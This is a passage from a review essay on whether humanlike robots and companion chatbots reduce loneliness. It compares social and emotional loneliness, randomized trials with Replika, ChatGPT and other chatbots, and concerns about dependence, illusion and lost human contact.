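Dividing loneliness by type may work better. *Social Versus Emotional Loneliness* presents four studies that separate social loneliness, the lack of a circle of friends, from emotional loneliness, the lack of a close bond. Emotionally lonely consumers responded less favorably to humanlike service robots than socially lonely consumers did, apparently because they ruminated more. This difference would not show up in a single loneliness score. The finding fits poorly with the idea that robots substitute for missing people, since someone without a close bond should have the most to gain from a humanlike companion.

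Culture can explain only part of the conflict. Dang and Liu provide the most direct evidence because they asked the same question in two countries, but results also differ within countries. In Germany, lonelier students trusted VIVA more, while lonelier participants in Horstmann and Boußard's laboratory tended to find the machine less sociable. Xiao and his co-authors found little or no link with loneliness in their survey in the United States. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), some studies suggest that people in countries such as China and Japan attribute more mind to technology than Westerners do. But this difference in averages does not explain why loneliness would raise ratings in one country and lower them in another.

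The evidence on appearance is somewhat better, because Jung and Hahn compared robots within a single study. Yet lonelier visitors responded socially to an industrial arm, so a robot does not need to look human to appeal to them. The arm's responsive movements may have compensated for its appearance. No one has separated the effect of a robot's physical presence from the other differences between watching a video and visiting an installation.

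The choice of measure is the easiest explanation to isolate, at least for chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) gave participants a 20-item loneliness scale on the first day, before they knew whether they would use Replika or play word games. They also asked three questions about the desire to connect, such as whether participants wanted or needed company right now. The desire to connect correlated with how humanlike participants later found the chatbot (ρ = .40), but loneliness had almost no correlation with it (ρ = .03).

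The same people rated the same chatbot, so culture, appearance and presence cannot explain the gap between the two correlations. The gap resembles the one Bartz and her co-authors found between attachment anxiety and loneliness. People with plenty of friends may also want more company, which could reconcile the weak results for loneliness with Dang and Liu's finding that connected people humanized robots more. However, the researchers did not manipulate the desire to connect, so it may not be the cause, and the result still needs testing with a physical robot.

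## Whether robots and chatbots meet social needs

Even if lonely people humanize a robot, its company may not make them less lonely. To find out, researchers have to measure people's loneliness, or their need for company, after they spend time with the robot.

In *Predictors of psychological anthropomorphization, mind perception, and the fulfillment of social needs*, Eyssel and Pfundmair (2015) examined what predicts how human an animal-like robot seems, how much of a mind people see in it, and how far it fulfills their social needs. In other research, Pfundmair (2015) asked whether gadgets can serve as "social surrogates" for people who have been ostracized. Gardner, Pickett and Knowles had earlier described such substitutes for company as a "temporary stopgap for our social hunger".

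Using a humanlike machine may ease a person's need for company without satisfying it. Christoforakos and Diefenbach (2022), in *Fulfilling social needs through anthropomorphic technology?*, call this a "social snack" and contrast it with saturation, in which people want less human company after using the machine. They describe conflicting results. Mourey and colleagues found that socially excluded participants expected to need the people close to them less after using humanlike products. Krämer and colleagues found a similar effect with a virtual agent whose movements responded to the participant, but only among people with a strong need to belong. Christoforakos and Diefenbach found no saturation in two experiments of their own with humanlike smartphones.

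A weaker wish for company is hard to interpret, because both satisfied people and people who have given up on others would report it. Loneliness questionnaires are more useful, since only the satisfied people should feel less lonely.

### Companion robots

In *Germ-Free Robotic Friends*, Penner and Eyssel cite two older studies as evidence that nonhuman company can reduce loneliness: a comparison of robotic and living dogs in nursing homes and a randomized trial of a companion robot. Newer results are mixed.

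In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (Baisch and Kolling, 2026), 29 older adults, some in nursing homes, kept the robot dinosaur Pleo where they lived. Most participants used Pleo slightly less over time, whether or not they were lonely. By the end they accepted the robot less in some respects than at the start, particularly if they had little social support. The researchers had expected the reverse, because such robots are meant for people with little support.

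Baisch and Kolling suggest that interacting with an artificial companion may make people more aware of their loneliness. The novelty may also have worn off, and those who had hoped for the most may have been the most disappointed. All 29 participants had the robot, so there was no control group to show how their loneliness would have changed without it.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) mapped 32 studies of older adults without grading their quality. The best evidence for robots comes from a two-month study of 60 people living alone, 30 with a care robot and 30 in a control group. Loneliness, social isolation and depression improved more in the robot group, but the study may overstate the benefit because the groups were small.

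Two other robot studies in the review are weaker. Fifteen single older adults became less lonely after repeated meetings with LOVOT, a small companion robot, but the study had no control group. Some users of another robot, Hyodol, also reported less loneliness, but the change was not statistically significant. Researchers who visit with a robot also give participants human attention, so a trial needs a control group that gets the same attention.

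In Horstmann and Boußard's laboratory study, participants who had talked to the humanlike robot NAO were no less lonely afterwards than those who had talked to Alexa (p = .672). The researchers also compared a humanlike with a machine-like way of speaking and found no difference, but that comparison is uninformative because participants did not notice the change in style.

### AI companions

Chatbots are easier than robots to test in large trials because people can use them on their own phones. Guingrich and Graziano, who cite Eyssel and Reich's experiment, tested whether anthropomorphism links chatbot use to changes in people's social lives. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games.

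The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. After one week, the chatbot users wanted company more than the players did, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale. The difference was similar after two weeks but no longer significant on day 21. If Replika had satisfied their need for company, the chatbot users should have wanted company less.

A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, but could easily miss a small benefit or harm.

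People who saw Replika as more human also said that it had affected their relationships more (ρ = .52), usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano then tested whether anthropomorphism helps explain the link between the desire for company and this social impact. In their statistical model, the indirect path through anthropomorphism accounted for 57% of that link.

Players who humanized the word games also reported a larger impact on their relationships, and the coefficient was almost the same as for the chatbot (0.31 and 0.30). Word games are unlikely to affect relationships by seeming human, so this link may partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings. The link between wanting company and anthropomorphism was specific to the chatbot (0.54 for Replika, 0.08 for the games). Anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on a separate social health scale, which asked about people's friendships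 and families without mentioning the chatbot.

Researchers have found clearer benefits immediately after a conversation. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested several versions of a chatbot. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend*, 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic version reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A helpful version without empathy had a small effect and a deliberately useless one had none, so passing the time by typing does not explain the benefit. The result held when people repeated the conversations daily for a week. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the marketing scholar Erik Hermann calls the finding evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

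*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested whether such relief builds up over time. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students texted a fellow student they didn't know, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% with the fellow student and by about 2% with either Sam or the journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

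UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling. A researcher who asked only about mood, or only about feelings straight after a conversation, might therefore have concluded that the chatbot worked. However, Metko notes in a summary for BrainPost that the human pairs had the advantage of having met in person at the start.

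Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) describe the largest trial in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. After four weeks, these participants were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they had nevertheless enjoyed the conversations.

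Enjoying a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it meets a social need. The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that they could detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations even with 8,000 people, so a statistically significant effect could still be very small.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but everyone used the chatbot, so the season or other events could explain the change.

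Their first analysis linked voice to less loneliness and personal topics to more loneliness. But it adjusted for time spent chatting, which the assigned conditions had changed, and such an adjustment can distort a randomized comparison. In a later version, the researchers reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness among chatbot users |
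|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| Li | 296 | 14 days | Fellow student or journal | Same as journal, higher than with a fellow student |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Usual behavior | Higher |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Other uses of ChatGPT | Slightly lower, but no group without a chatbot |

The comparison groups may explain some of the disagreement. The French control group carried on as usual, while the other participants had to talk about personal matters every day. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. If so, writing about the same matters in a diary might have done similar harm, but only a trial with a diary group could test this.

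### From robots to fluent chatbots

Fluency does not seem to be enough for a robot or chatbot to meet social needs. Many social robots can say very little, and Penner and Eyssel recommended robots that can hold a conversation. But in a study that Zhang and Qin describe, engineers fitted a robot with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The robot replied faster and its conversation seemed more natural, but users' ratings of its companionship hardly changed.

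Empathetic wording is not enough either. According to UBC News, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. Nicholas Epley, who helped develop the three-factor theory, gave Osmonbekov a different explanation, that a chatbot does not make people feel that someone knows them. Both explanations would apply equally to a robot, and both are compatible with anthropomorphism, since a person can see a mind in a machine without feeling needed or known by it.

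Baisch and Kolling saw interest in Pleo fade, and something similar happened with an older chatbot, Mitsuku. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku over three weeks. The participants came to like it less and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was much less capable than current chatbots, so this result may not carry over to them.

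Chatbot results may not apply to robots for other reasons too. A robot shares a room with its owner and can respond to touch, which could matter to someone who lives alone. A chatbot is on the user's phone all day, which makes heavy use easier. The participants also differed, since most robot studies involved older people, while the chatbot trials mainly involved students and other adults who had not sought help for loneliness.

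Older people may benefit more from conversation with a machine. Zhang and Qin describe a study of 291 older adults living alone in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker became less lonely over two months. But participants chose how often to use it, and those already recovering from a lonely period may have used it more because they had more energy. In an eight-week experiment with 110 older adults living alone, a stronger sense of a chatbot's social presence had no significant effect on isolation.

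### Robots for new students and a listener who does not reject

Penner and Eyssel propose placing robots where situational loneliness is likely, such as universities, where new students may have moved to a city without knowing anyone, and homes where people live alone or are in quarantine. Their data suggested that people whose loneliness had recently increased were more willing to discuss light topics with NAO, so they recommend robots that can exchange small talk.

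Li's trial tested something close to the university proposal, with a chatbot instead of a robot. It suggests that a university would do better to introduce new students to one another, since many of them are looking for company at the same time. Quarantine is a less clear case because, although people in quarantine can still text each other as Li's pairs did, those pairs had first met face to face.

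Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC News that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The case for a machine companion is strongest when the realistic alternative is no company.

Penner and Eyssel's second proposal is that chronically lonely people could tell a robot about painful experiences without fear of rejection. Talking might bring relief, and it would not risk a friendship by burdening someone with too much too soon. The relief is plausible, since mood improved among Sam's users.

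But this proposal has two difficulties. Chronically lonely people are often less willing to accept a robot, and a listener that accepts everyone gives them no evidence about how people would respond. If expecting rejection keeps them lonely, they may need to find out that some people do not reject them. Practicing with a robot could still help them do that, but a trial would have to measure whether they went on to talk to people.

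Penner and Eyssel also draw on Sherry Turkle's book *Alone Together* for the idea that social robots may create an illusion of social connection, which may be enough to satisfy some people's need to belong. They call creating such an illusion "ethically problematic", but weigh this against the advantages robots have over human company.

### Dependence, deception and lost human contact

Critics worry that people will become dependent on a companion that is always available and never tires of them. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so dependence may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

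Guingrich and Graziano found little sign that chatbot use became a habit. Four weeks after their trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied had continued, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. They also compared 31 psychologically vulnerable chatbot users with the other 47 and found no significant difference in how much the chatbot had affected their relationships.

This is reassuring about the average person who tries a chatbot for a study, but less so about people who seek one out. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, about 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. If dependence develops in a small minority of committed users, trials that recruit the general public will include few of them.

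The objection about deception depends on what users believe. Most know that they are talking to a machine. In a survey of 37 people by Christoforakos and Diefenbach, 97% rejected the statement that a voice assistant satisfies their desire to interact with other humans. But people may understate their attachment, because the eight people the researchers interviewed tended to think it silly or inappropriate to meet social needs through technology.

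Knowing that a companion is artificial does not remove the illusion entirely. Christoforakos and Diefenbach cite research by Kim and Sundar in which people denied treating a website as human while attributing personal traits to it. The argument that users know the companion is artificial is also weaker for people with cognitive impairment, to whom researchers already offer companion robots. Trials can test whether the comfort is real, but not whether comfort based on an illusion is wrong. So far, there is better evidence for a brief improvement in mood than for a lasting reduction in loneliness.

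The objection that people lose human contact has the most direct experimental support. Fréget and colleagues randomly assigned the conversations, so the conversations probably caused participants to eat dinner alone more often. Participants also spent less time in person with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov.

Observational evidence is consistent with this. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced human interaction. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study in which loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use predicted more loneliness. Such a cycle would make single surveys misleading, because a correlation between loneliness and chatbot use would reflect effects in both directions.

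Guingrich and Graziano, however, found no significant effect on relationships, and their chatbot users temporarily wanted more company. Li's team also found no sign that Sam made students lonelier. Those trials were much smaller than the French one, so they could have missed an effect of the same size. The risk also depends on how much company a person has to lose. A chatbot can take the place of dinner with friends. People who already eat alone every night have no such company to lose, though a chatbot might still make them less likely to look for it.
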